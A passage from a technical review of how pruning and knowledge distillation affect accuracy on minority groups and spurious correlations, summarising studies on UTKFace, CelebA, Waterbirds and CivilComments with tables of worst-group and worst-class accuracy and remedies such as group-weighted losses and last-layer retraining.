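A pruned network is an altered copy of the original, so their weights correspond and there is a distance d between them. A distilled student usually has a different number of weights from its teacher and starts from random values, so there is no d to put in the formula.

In self-distillation, the teacher and student have matching lists of weights, but we still can't learn anything about the student from a Taylor expansion around the teacher. The student starts from new random values, and two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, so their weights can be far apart even when their outputs are identical.

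Like any other network, the student has group gradients that nearly cancel at the end of training. They would matter if someone then pruned the student, but they do not explain why its accuracy gap differs from the teacher's.

### Retraining with a penalty or a constraint

If differences in gradients and curvature between groups cause the harm, removing those differences should reduce it. Tran and colleagues first wrote this as a constraint on training, but calculating the gradient length and largest eigenvalue for every group at every step took more than ten times as long as a simpler version, which requires each group's loss to equal the overall loss. For each group, the simpler version adds a penalty to the training loss equal to the violation times a multiplier that grows for as long as the violation lasts.

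They write that the full version gives fairer results, but their figures are mixed. With the full version, the gap between the best and worst class was smaller on two datasets of digits but larger on the UTKFace age and sex tasks.

In one test, they trained a small network to classify ethnicity and measured the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served age groups. Without any remedy, heavy pruning narrowed the gap, from 17.9 points at 30% sparsity to 13.4 at 90%. Retraining the pruned network with the penalty cut the gap at 90% sparsity to 5.0 points, but average accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%, so much of the narrowing probably came from losses in the better-served groups. At 70% sparsity, the penalty slightly widened the gap, from 15.2 to 16.3 points.

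Equal losses are also an odd target for repairing the effects of pruning, because the unpruned network may have served the groups unequally to begin with. Hashemizadeh and colleagues instead limit each group's excess accuracy gap, its drop in accuracy beyond the overall drop. The user sets a tolerance, such as one percentage point, and retraining works as follows:

1. For each group, record whether the network classified the 40 most recent training images correctly.
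2. Use these records to estimate the group's excess accuracy gap.
3. If the excess is above the tolerance, raise the group's multiplier. If it is below, lower the multiplier, but never below zero.
4. Update the weights to reduce the ordinary loss plus, for each group, the multiplier times its excess loss.

Step 4 uses the loss because accuracy changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient. Step 3 still uses accuracy, so the tolerance can be read directly as an amount of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, with the classes as groups, the method increased the median running time by about 2%.

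The next table compares three ways of retraining the pruned MobileNet on the ethnicity task at 92.5% sparsity. The equal-loss method is Hashemizadeh and colleagues' improved version of the penalty from Tran and colleagues. The accuracy-gap method used a tolerance of one point.

| Group | Training: ordinary | Training: equal loss | Training: accuracy gap | Test: ordinary | Test: equal loss | Test: accuracy gap |
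|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 96.8 | 95.9 | 93.2 | 86.3 | 85.1 | 85.5 |
| Black | 98.0 | 97.2 | 92.9 | 83.8 | 82.8 | 83.0 |
| Asian | 98.2 | 97.6 | 92.8 | 84.6 | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| Indian | 96.3 | 95.9 | 93.9 | 73.8 | 73.4 | 76.3 |
| Others | 69.4 | 82.5 | 95.4 | 28.5 | 30.9 | 31.8 |

On the training images, the accuracy-gap constraint almost removed the uneven effect of pruning. The largest excess gap fell from 25.3 points to 1.1, just above the tolerance, but the constraint also lowered training accuracy for the other four groups by 2 to 5 points. Test accuracy on Others rose by only 3.3 points, not much more than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100 at the same sparsity, the constraint cut the largest excess gap from 3.0 to 1.6 points on training images, but only from 14.3 to 13.8 on test images. Hashemizadeh and colleagues conclude that none of the remedies they tried reduced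 the uneven effect on unseen data.

Memorisation may explain the failure. The unpruned network classified 99.5% of the training photographs of Others correctly but only 29.2% of the test photographs, so it had mostly memorised the training labels without learning anything general about this catch-all category. Pruning removed many of those memorised labels and the constraint made the network memorise them again, but neither step had much effect on new faces. When Hashemizadeh and colleagues left Others out of the data, ordinary retraining produced networks with little disparity.

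### Sparse CelebA networks with little added bias

Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, pruned ResNet-18 networks on CelebA, as Hooker and colleagues had done, and reached sparsities of 90% to 95% without a substantial rise in bias. Their setup differed in three main ways:

- They compared all of the network's weights with each other and deleted the smallest, instead of deleting the same fraction from every layer. Layers with many unneeded weights then lose more.
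- They trained for longer, with 100 passes through the data for most networks.
- They trained each network to predict all 40 of CelebA's attributes at once, such as blond hair, smiling and wavy hair, instead of hair colour alone.

The table gives average accuracy over the 40 attributes. It also gives the AUC, which is the probability that a network scores a random photograph with the attribute above a random one without it. The AUC does not depend on the cut-off that turns scores into answers.

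| Sparsity | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 90.4 | 80.5 |
| 80% | 90.8 | 81.0 |
| 90% | 91.0 | 81.3 |
| 95% | 91.3 | 81.5 |
| 98% | 91.5 | 81.5 |
| 99% | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| 99.5% | 91.1 | 79.7 |

The pruned networks were more accurate than the unpruned network at every sparsity, and their AUC was higher up to 99% sparsity. Iofinova and colleagues credit the better pruning method and the longer training, but they did not test each change separately against the earlier setup. The sparsity at which harm begins also depends on the size of the network. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and keeps about 550,000 at 95% sparsity, whereas the MobileNet in the UTKFace experiments kept only about 199,000 at 92.5%.

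Their main measure of bias is bias amplification, which compares a group's share of the people a network labels with an attribute to its share of the people who have that attribute. If 80% of the people with wavy hair are women, but 85% of those the network labels wavy-haired are women, the amplification is 0.05. They measured it for four characteristics annotated in CelebA: male, young, chubby and pale skin. It rose slightly between 90% and 95% sparsity and more steeply above that. Most attributes with high amplification in the unpruned network also had high amplification in the sparsest networks.

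Bias amplification barely rose with sparsity in networks trained on one attribute at a time, but these networks were more biased before pruning. For predicting an oval face, amplification by sex was 0.15 in the unpruned single-attribute network and 0.04 in the unpruned joint one. The unpruned single-attribute networks were about as biased as joint networks at 99.5% sparsity. When bias doesn't rise with sparsity, it can therefore be because pruning had little bias left to add.

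Bias amplification can also stay constant while an accuracy gap grows. Suppose 20% of women and 2% of men are blond, the two groups are equally large, and a network finds 90% of the blond people in each group with no false positives. If pruning lowers that to 80% in both groups, accuracy falls by 2 points for women and 0.2 for men. Women still make up the same share of the people labelled blond, so amplification does not change. Something similar may have happened in these networks. Before pruning, they predicted the rarer value of each attribute on average 90% as often as it occurred, and at 99.5% sparsity, 81% as often. The results therefore do not contradict the widening accuracy gaps that Hooker and colleagues found in CelebA, though they show that heavy pruning need not lower average accuracy.

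Iofinova and colleagues link the rise in bias to uncertainty. The share of predictions with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 was roughly twice as high in joint networks with 99.5% sparsity as in unpruned ones. They used separate validation photographs to choose a new cut-off for each attribute, so that the network predicted the attribute as often as it occurred. This almost eliminated bias amplification at sparsities up to 90%, without using information about sex or age. In the sparsest networks, replacing predictions with human labels for the 5% of photographs about which the unpruned network was least certain cut average amplification by 23%.

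### Light pruning and selective pruning

In speech recognition, pruning can hurt one group before the overall loss of accuracy is obvious. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* removes whole layers from Whisper's encoder and measures the share of words the network gets wrong. With light pruning, the error rate rose by 0.9 points for Black speakers and fell by 2.5 points for Native American speakers, and no other ethnic group's rate changed significantly. At a pruning depth of four layers, the error rate was higher for every group. It rose from 13.7% to 16.3% for Asian speakers and from 27.2% to 34.3% for Black speakers, which widened the gap between them from 13.5 to 18.0 points. The gap between socioeconomic groups did not change.

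Which parts of a network are pruned can matter more than how many. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, kept a trained network's weights fixed and learned which of its filters, or groups of weights, to switch off. Their training objective counts rare combinations of label and group more heavily and penalises any information about the group in the network's final features. They tested the method on classifying hair colour in CelebA, using test photographs in which hair colour and sex are unrelated. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 87.5% after the method removed about 67% of the weights. In that test, the method had no annotations of sex during training and used the outputs of a briefly trained second network instead.

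Selecting filters by magnitude did not have this benefit. On images of digits whose background colour usually matched the digit in training, deleting the filters with the smallest weights never raised accuracy above the unpruned network's. The learned selection raised it from 88.9% to 96.1%, and most of the gain came from the extra weight on rare combinations of digit and colour.

When at least 99% of the training images in a harder set of photographs followed the misleading pattern, the selected subnetworks were no more accurate than the original network until De Moura Matos and colleagues trained the subnetworks' weights further.

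### Do larger networks serve minorities better?

Studies of networks built at different sizes and trained on ordinary labels are relevant to the capacity effect in distillation. Most of them report worst-group error, the highest error rate of any subgroup. They also use data with a spurious correlation, a feature that goes with the label in most training examples but does not determine it. In CelebA, for example, most blond people are women, so a network can use sex as a shortcut for predicting hair colour.

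*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that larger models can be worse for minority subgroups. The researchers gave each subgroup equal total weight in the loss, so each blond man counted for much more than each blond woman, and then varied model size. Their second dataset, Waterbirds, shows land birds and water birds, usually against a matching background. They also simulated data with a strong misleading feature and a weaker reliable one.

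| Data | Worst-group test error, best small model | Worst-group test error, large models that fit all training data |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, hair colour | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulated | 28.5% | about 55% |

Average error fell as model size increased in all three cases. Sagawa and colleagues argue that a small model cannot memorise the heavily weighted minority examples, so it has to learn a feature that works for everyone. A large model can use the shortcut for the majority and memorise the few exceptions, which does not help it classify new members of the minority. Their simulations support this explanation. When they removed the misleading feature or made the groups equal in size, the large models had the lowest worst-group error.

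This need not conflict with Feldman's theory that memorising rare examples helps, because that theory concerns examples whose labels nothing else in the data explains. Blond men share their hair colour with blond women, so the model could have learned a general feature, but memorising the men let it fit their labels without using that feature.

The result depends on the extra weight on minorities. Under ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every model size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested ordinary training more widely, on several families of image classifiers and the language model BERT. Larger models never did clearly worse on the worst group. Among models pretrained on other data, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs. A ResNet-152 had about 18% less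 worst-group error on Waterbirds than a ResNet-18. Size made little difference on CelebA or in models trained from random weights.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the benefit of size depends on how training balances the classes, even for pre-trained models. They tested models with 3.4 million to 101 million weights. With a suitable balancing method, increasing model size raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points among models that fitted all their training data, and by up to 40 among those that did not. With unbalanced classes or an unsuitable method, larger models had the same or lower worst-group accuracy, and the drop was largest on a dataset of online comments.

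The suitable way to balance the classes differed between datasets. Deleting examples from the larger class until the classes were equal in size worked on CelebA because the only small subgroup, blond men, is in the smaller class and lost no photographs. It did harm on Waterbirds because it removed many of the few photographs of land birds over water. Showing the smaller class more often kept all the data, but worst-group accuracy on CelebA collapsed during long training. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, since the network trained repeatedly on the same few photographs of blond men.

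A small student can therefore have a larger or smaller gap than its teacher before distillation has any effect. Under ordinary training from pre-trained weights, the smaller network tends to do worse on the worst group. If training gives minorities extra weight, the smaller network can do much better on that group than the larger one, provided it is too small to memorise the minority examples.

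## Distillation when the training data contain spurious correlations

A network that relies on a shortcut fails on the examples where the shortcut misleads, even if every class is common. Experiments on spurious correlations therefore define each subgroup by both a label and a misleading feature. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water or land. In the training set, 95% of the water birds are over water and 95% of the land birds are over land, so a network that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds, so the same network would classify half of the test images correctly.

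The accuracies below are for a ResNet-18 that Kenfack, Aïvodji and Kahou (2024), in *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation*, trained on one-hot labels.

| Group | Training images | Share of test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 3,498 | 38.9% | 99.3% |
| Land birds on water | 184 | 38.9% | 74.0% |
| Water birds on land | 56 | 11.1% | 54.1% |
| Water birds on water | 1,057 | 11.1% | 93.4% |

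Researchers calculate average accuracy in two ways. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, which gives this network 96.5%. Kenfack and colleagues average over the test images, which gives 83.8%. The two minority groups make up half of the test images, so poor accuracy on those groups sharply lowers the second average.

### Ten teachers and one small student

Several networks voting together are often more accurate on minority groups than a single network. On Waterbirds, voting among ResNet-18 networks raised worst-group accuracy from 54.1% to 59.3%. Running many networks takes a lot of compute, so Kenfack and colleagues tested whether one student could gain the same benefit. They trained teachers that differed only in their random initialization, averaged the soft labels of ten of them at T = 4, and trained a small student on those labels alone (α = 1).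 The teachers were ResNet-50 networks for images and BERT models for CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, in which mentions of demographic groups are the misleading feature.

| Dataset | Measure | Teacher | Small model, one-hot labels | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average | 85.7 | 83.8 | 79.2 |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 65.6 | 54.1 | 46.4 |
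| CelebA | Average | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| CelebA | Worst group | 37.5 | 32.3 | 28.8 |
| CivilComments | Average | 90.0 | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| CivilComments | Worst group | 75.9 | 75.5 | 74.7 |

When the gap is measured as average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy, the capacity effect widened it by 9.6 points on Waterbirds, 5.3 on CelebA and 0.5 on CivilComments. The label effect widened it by 3.1, 3.5 and 1.6 points, respectively. On Waterbirds the gap understates the harm, because the teachers' labels lowered average accuracy by 4.6 points and worst-group accuracy by 7.7. CivilComments was the only dataset where average accuracy rose while worst-group accuracy fell, and the fall was within the variation between runs.

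Another common method, which picks one teacher at random for each batch of images, did more damage. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 39.6%, 14.5 points below the one-hot student. This is a larger drop than the "up to 10%" that Kenfack and colleagues give in their summary.

When Kenfack and colleagues used ResNet-50 students instead, distillation lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by only 1.9 points, compared with 7.7 for ResNet-18. They therefore attribute the larger drop to the student's small size. The harm from the teachers' labels evidently depends partly on the student's capacity.

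### How averaging can favor the majority

Kenfack and colleagues use gradients to explain the harm. With two classes, the gradient from each teacher's soft label moves the student's probability towards the teacher's and is proportional to the difference between them. Averaging several teachers averages these gradients.

1. Take a training image of a water bird on land, and a student that gives "water bird" a probability of 0.5.
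2. Suppose three teachers give it 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Their pushes are −0.3, −0.2 and +0.4.
3. The average push is −0.03, so the student moves slightly away from the right answer, although one teacher strongly favors it.
4. On an image whose background matches the bird, all the teachers give the right answer a high probability, so their pushes add up.
5. Such images make up 95% of the training set, so the total update mostly strengthens whatever works on them, including attention to the background.

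Steps 2 and 3 require teachers that misclassify rare training images. The standard ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues classified every Waterbirds training image correctly. If these teachers did too, they would seldom outvote each other in this way, and only the last two steps would explain the harm.

The proposed remedy gives more weight to teachers that disagree with a model known to use the shortcut. For each training image, it works as follows:

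1. Calculate the gradient of the student's distillation loss for each teacher, and for a biased model trained on one-hot labels without any correction.
2. Measure the similarity between each teacher's gradient and the biased model's, from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions).
3. Give each teacher a weight of 1 minus its similarity.
4. Average the teachers' losses using these weights, and update the student.

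All three datasets have two classes, so the gradients for one image point in either the same direction or opposite directions, and each weight is 0 or 2. If the biased model assigns a probability of 0.1 to the water bird in the example above, the teachers at 0.2 and 0.3 get weight 0, and only the teacher at 0.9 affects the update. If every teacher's gradient points in the same direction as the biased model's, all the weights are 0, and the formula is undefined because it divides by their sum.

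With ordinary teachers, the reweighting raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 46.4% to 55.0%, about what the small model reached when trained on one-hot labels. Giving some teachers more weight than others could help only a little because every teacher had learned the shortcut.

### Retraining the last layer

A network's last layer combines the features from earlier layers into one score per class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that a network can learn good features for the bird and still base its answer on the background. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds images with the usual 95% correlation between bird type and background. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the same birds against plain grey. Even a network trained only on matching backgrounds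 scored 94% on the grey images and 38.4% on the ordinary ones.

They therefore kept the earlier layers fixed and retrained only the last one, on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. This amounts to fitting a logistic regression, so it takes very little computation. The method fails if the earlier layers have already discarded the useful features. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that this can happen and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by retraining on features from all layers.

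Kenfack and colleagues corrected their teachers this way before distilling them. The next table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, last layer retrained | 90.9 | 90.1 | 77.9 |
| Small model, one-hot labels | 54.1 | 32.3 | 75.5 |
| Small model, last layer retrained | 86.7 | 88.9 | 76.5 |
| Student of retrained teachers, plain average | 82.9 | 83.4 | 75.0 |
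| Student of retrained teachers, reweighted | 87.9 | 91.9 | 75.9 |

On the two image datasets, most of the correction passed to the student through the soft labels alone. But retraining the student's last layer worked better than plain distillation on all three datasets, so an engineer who can retrain the student on balanced data gains nothing from a plain average of corrected teachers. On the image datasets, the reweighted average did better than retraining, but its 1.2-point lead on Waterbirds is within the variation between runs.

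Kenfack and colleagues also mixed corrected and uncorrected teachers in groups of five. With only one corrected teacher, the reweighting raised worst-group accuracy substantially, while the other methods mostly followed the uncorrected teachers.

### How a student can relearn the shortcut

A debiased teacher can still produce a biased student. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, distilled ResNet-50 and BERT teachers into ResNet-18 and DistilBERT students on the ordinary, biased training data. The teachers had been trained with group DRO, which focuses on whichever group has the highest loss. The table again gives worst-group accuracy.

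| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, group DRO | 90.8 | 90.7 | 78.9 |
| Small model, one-hot labels | 33.8 | 44.1 | 57.5 |
| Small model, group DRO | 81.1 | 86.4 | 77.3 |
| Distilled, α = 0.5 | 67.9 | 62.0 | 69.1 |
| Distilled, α = 1 | 84.9 | 84.4 | 74.0 |
| Distilled, last layer transplanted | 71.4 | 89.0 | 74.0 |
| Distilled, transplanted and upweighted | 87.5 | 89.5 | 75.0 |

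The mixing weight has the opposite effect here than it did on long-tailed data, where relying less on the teacher protected rare classes. On Waterbirds, replacing half of the teacher's influence with one-hot labels lowered worst-group accuracy by 17 points. Training on one-hot labels encourages the student to use the background, while training on the corrected teacher's outputs does not.

The small models trained with group DRO are the fairest baseline for the capacity effect, because they share the teacher's training objective. On Waterbirds, the smaller size lowered worst-group accuracy by 9.7 points, and the teacher's labels (at α = 1) recovered 3.8 of them. On CelebA and CivilComments, the labels lowered it by a further 2.0 and 3.3 points. The baselines also vary between papers. A ResNet-18 trained on one-hot labels reached 33.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds here and 54.1% in the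 experiments of Kenfack and colleagues, a difference larger than most of the effects under study.

Even at α = 1, a student can match a corrected teacher by using the shortcut, because the background predicts the teacher's answer on most training images. Wu, Lubana and colleagues demonstrated this kind of shortcut use with artificial images in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* Each image combined a CIFAR-10 photograph, a picture of clothing, and a patch of random pixels whose position depended on the class. When the images given to both teacher and student included the patch, a student the same size as its teacher learned to use the patch and ignored the two pictures. A student could also learn to use the clothing, which its teacher had never seen, if the clothing matched the patch in the distillation data.

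Lee and Lee's remedy has three steps:

1. Train a small network in the ordinary way and list the training images that it misclassifies. Many of these are images on which the shortcut fails.
2. Copy the teacher's last layer into the student and freeze it, with a small trainable layer in front if the sizes do not match.
3. Train the rest of the student to reproduce the features that feed the teacher's last layer, and count each listed image 50 times as heavily as the others.

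The extra weight on the listed images matters more than the transplant. On Waterbirds, the transplant alone scored 71.4%, worse than plain distillation. Upweighting without the transplant scored 86.3%, close to the 87.5% for both together. A weight of 5 gave only 76.6%, so the weight needs tuning, which requires some images with group annotations.

Lee and Lee also replaced the training images with unlabelled ImageNet photographs, which do not share the Waterbirds correlation. Without any upweighting, this raised the transplanted student's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 71.4% to 82.1%, so the biased images had caused much of the harm. On CelebA the same change lowered worst-group accuracy from 89.0% to 80.6%, perhaps because ImageNet photographs resemble celebrity portraits less than they resemble the Waterbirds images.

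Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, train a small classifier on an early layer of the student and upweight the images that it gets confidently wrong. They use an early layer because networks tend to learn simple features such as backgrounds there. After one pass through the Waterbirds data, the early layers misclassified nearly all of the minority images. Only 10% to 20% of the misclassified images belonged to the minority, so the method also uses confidence. It updates the image weights after every pass and reached 89.8% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, 2.3 points above Lee and Lee's method.

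### Weighting each group's distillation loss

If the training data have group annotations, the distillation loss can use them directly. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (Vilouras, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives each group a weight that grows while its distillation loss stays high. After each batch, the method multiplies a group's weight by *e* to the power of 0.01 times its loss, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If one group's loss stays 1 higher than another's, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows by about 1% per batch, and by about 170% over a hundred batches.

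The distillation experiment used the Waterbirds dataset with α = 0.9 and temperature T = 4. The average accuracies weight each group by its share of the training set, the conventional adjustment.

| Model | Average | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 teacher, group DRO | 90.9 | 86.8 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-18, group DRO | 86.0 | 79.6 | 6.4 |
| ResNet-18, plain distillation | 95.2 | 78.0 | 17.2 |
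| ResNet-18, group-weighted distillation | 86.6 | 81.7 | 4.9 |

Plain distillation raised the small network's average accuracy by 9.2 points and lowered its worst-group accuracy by 1.6, so the gap grew by 10.8 points, mostly because the majority gained. The student's average exceeded the teacher's, as one would expect if the student had relearned a shortcut that is right for 95% of the weight in that average. But the ResNet-18 baseline used group DRO and this student did not, so the wider gap reflects the loss of group weighting as well as the teacher's labels.

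The group-weighted student was more accurate on the worst group than the group-DRO baseline, but its average accuracy was far below that of plain distillation. Vilouras and colleagues also tested heart scans, where one scanner type had only two training patients per class. Accuracy on that scanner rose from 55.8% to 62.8% in one test and from 64.2% to 66.5% in another. This is weak evidence because the test sets had only six and sixteen patients, respectively, and accuracy varied by several points between runs.

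### Does the correction survive in other models?

Cheng and colleagues tested a wider range of corrections on both language and image tasks. They trained models of five sizes from the BERT, T5, ResNet and ViT families, using eight debiasing methods and ordinary training. The language tasks were MultiNLI and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. To measure robustness, they used sentence pairs written to defeat shortcuts such as counting shared words for the language tasks, and accuracy on the worst group for the image tasks.

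On average, the teacher scored 5.1 points higher than the student on ordinary test data and 7.3 points higher on the hard data. Models of the same size trained with and without a teacher differed by only 1.4 points on the ordinary data and 0.7 points on the hard data. Most of the lost robustness therefore came with the smaller size, and the teacher's labels made little difference on average.

The pattern is clearer in the image models than in that average. Distilling a mid-sized teacher into the smallest student raised the student's overall accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered its worst-group accuracy by 3.3, compared with training the same student without a teacher. Worst-group accuracy fell by 7.5 points with the second-largest teacher but by 1.9 with the largest, so the harm did not consistently rise or fall with teacher size. Distillation slightly raised worst-group accuracy when teacher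 and student were both of the largest size.

Cheng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the language models' activations. On ordinary examples, the activations in each student layer resembled those at the corresponding depth of the teacher, but on the hard examples they diverged in the middle and later layers. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that distilled students become overconfident, and that matching a teacher's scores interferes with the debiasing objective.

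They also found that attention heads, the components that pass information between words, tended to raise the score of the final answer in the teachers and lower it in the distilled students. But the heads also lowered it in small models trained without a teacher, so shrinking the model is a more likely cause than distilling it.

They tested three remedies, and the table shows how far the student remained behind the teacher with each.

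| Remedy | Ordinary test data | Hard test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Cleaner or group-balanced training data | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| A chain of students, each one size smaller | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Starting the student from the teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 |

Better data helped most, but it isn't specific to distillation because it also removes the shortcut from ordinary training. The success of the chain is more surprising, because each extra round of distillation in the ridge example shrank the minority's signal further. In these experiments, the benefit of smaller steps in model size seems to have outweighed that loss. Initializing the student with the teacher's weights, or with its first few layers if the student is smaller, reduced the difference on hard data by less than a point.

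### A minority's share and its error

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei derive formulas for the errors of a teacher and a student in a regression with a minority group. The teacher is weaker than the student, the reverse of compression. Both models have all the features they need to predict the label, so the formulas don't cover a student that is too small, but they show how the minority group's share of the training data affects its error.

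The label depends on core features, such as a bird's shape, plus noise of variance σ². A group feature x, such as the background, has mean 0 in the majority group, mean μ in the minority group, and variance v within each. The teacher's coefficients on the core features can vary with x. The true coefficients do not, so any variation the teacher learns comes from fitting noise.

The effect resembles fitting a line to noisy points. The line's expected squared error is smallest at the average x of the training data and grows with the squared distance from it. If the minority makes up 10% of the training set, with minority examples centred on μ and majority examples on 0, the average x is 0.1μ. The squared distance from that average is 0.81μ² at the minority's centre and 0.01μ² at the majority's.

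With d core features and n training examples, the teacher's error is

σ² × (d/n) × [p + (test share − training share)² × μ²/v]

where p is 1 plus the number of group features. The test share is the minority's share of the test set, which is 1 when testing on the minority alone and 0 when testing on the majority alone. With one group feature and μ²/v = 10, the bracket is 2 + 8.1 = 10.1 for the minority and 2 + 0.1 = 2.1 for the majority. A balanced training set would make both squared distances 0.25 and the two errors equal.

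The student trains on the teacher's predictions for a large unlabelled dataset, which has its own minority share. Suppose the student's group features are unrelated to the teacher's. It then cannot reproduce the way the teacher's errors vary with x, so it learns their average over the unlabelled data. Its bracket becomes

1 + (unlabelled share − training share)² × μ²/v

for both groups. If the unlabelled data also have a 10% minority, this equals 1, and the student improves on its teacher for both groups. If they are balanced, it equals 1 + 0.16 × 10 = 2.6, which is still far better than the teacher for the minority but worse than the teacher for the majority. The more the student's group features resemble the teacher's, the more of the teacher's error it copies and the less it improves.

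The formulas account for how the average x changes with the minority's share, but they omit the extra variance from mixing two groups, which raises the variance of x in the training data from v to v + 0.09μ². Including it lowers the teacher's values from 10.1 and 2.1 to 5.8 and 1.6, and the student's from 2.6 to 1.8. This makes the minority's disadvantage smaller but doesn't change the direction of the comparisons.

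Liu, Dong and Lei tested the predictions on real images by training only the last layers of pretrained networks. When the teacher was trained on balanced Waterbirds data, raising the minority's share of the unlabelled images from 0 to 50% increased the student's gain over its teacher in all ten teacher-student pairs, for both average and worst-group accuracy. When the teacher was trained on data with the usual 5% minority, the average gain shrank as the unlabelled images became more balanced.

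## Why a fairer or more robust teacher may not give a fairer student

In the Waterbirds experiments, teachers that no longer relied on the background passed much of that correction to their students. This suggests training the teacher for whatever we want from the student, including high accuracy on the hardest class. Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* and found that its success depended on how they trained the student.

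They used three training objectives:

- The standard objective averages the loss over all training images, so common classes count for more.
- The balanced objective averages the loss within each class, then gives every class equal weight.
- The worst-class objective also averages the loss within each class, but minimises only the largest of these averages. Wang and colleagues call it the robust objective.

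Pairing any teacher objective with any student objective gives nine combinations. If all classes are equally common, the standard and balanced objectives are the same, so only four combinations remain.

The students learned from soft labels alone (α = 1), so an image could count toward several classes. If the teacher gives an image 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for fox, the image counts as 0.7 of a cat and 0.3 of a fox. The student's loss on foxes is the average of its losses over all images, weighted by the teacher's probability for fox on each image.

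Wang and colleagues prove that, under all three objectives, an ideal classifier gives the same underlying probabilities, rescaled class by class. Suppose 90% of the images are cats and 10% are foxes, and one blurred image is a cat with probability 0.8 and a fox with probability 0.2. The standard objective gives 0.8 and 0.2. The balanced objective divides each probability by the class's share of the images, which gives 0.89 and 2. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.31 and 0.69, so the answer changes from "cat" to "fox". The worst-class objective also multiplies each figure by a class weight.

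### Finding the class weights

Minimising the largest class loss directly is difficult, because a small batch of images gives a poor estimate of which class is worst. Wang and colleagues instead trained the student as follows:

1. Give every class a weight, with the weights summing to 1.
2. Measure the student's error rate on each class, using held-out images.
3. Raise the weights of the classes with high error rates, using the same exponential rule that Vilouras and colleagues applied to groups.
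4. Train the student for a few steps with the new weights, and return to step 2.

Multiplying each class's loss by its weight would have little effect on a large network, because such a network can fit every training image, which brings all the class losses close to zero whatever the weights. The weights therefore enter the loss as margins, as the α values do in AdaMargin, though here they reflect the student's own errors. The loss uses an adjusted weight for each class, which is the class's weight divided by its share of the teacher's probabilities. When the true class is fox, the loss raises the student's score for "cat" by the logarithm of the ratio of fox's adjusted weight to cat's. If fox has twice cat's weight and a tenth of its share, the ratio is 20 and the loss adds 3.0 to the cat score.

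The held-out images were half of the usual test set, which has equal numbers of every class. In CIFAR-100-LT, the rarest class has about 5 training images but about 50 held-out images. The method uses the held-out images only to set the class weights. Plain distillation does not use them that way, so part of the method's advantage may come from this extra information. Wang and colleagues tried labeling the held-out images with the teacher and with human annotators.

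### Which teachers produced the best students

On TinyImageNet, with the standard objective for both networks, a ResNet-18 teacher had an average accuracy of 56.79% and a worst-class accuracy of 8.42%. Its student, also a ResNet-18, had 57.83% and 6.32%. These changes are in the same direction as those Lukasik and colleagues found on ImageNet, but the evidence for a drop in worst-class accuracy is weak. Each class has only about 25 test images, so one image changes a class's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, and the standard errors of the worst-class accuracies are 1.88 for the teacher and 2.31 for the student.

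The next table shows worst-class accuracy for ResNet-56 teachers and students. The last two columns are for students trained with the worst-class objective.

| Dataset | Teacher's objective | Teacher | Standard student | Worst-class student, teacher's held-out labels | Worst-class student, true held-out labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 86.48 | 87.66 | 90.94 | 89.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-class | 90.09 | 90.12 | 85.14 | 87.32 |
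| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 42.22 | 43.81 | 39.18 | 44.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | Worst-class | 43.42 | 48.20 | 30.42 | 42.68 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | Standard | 57.26 | 36.67 | 63.85 | 73.59 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | Balanced | 68.52 | 66.96 | 75.56 | 75.43 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | Worst-class | 74.80 | 71.15 | 69.21 | 74.70 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Standard | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.05 | 12.28 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Balanced | 3.75 | 2.39 | 12.52 | 11.94 |
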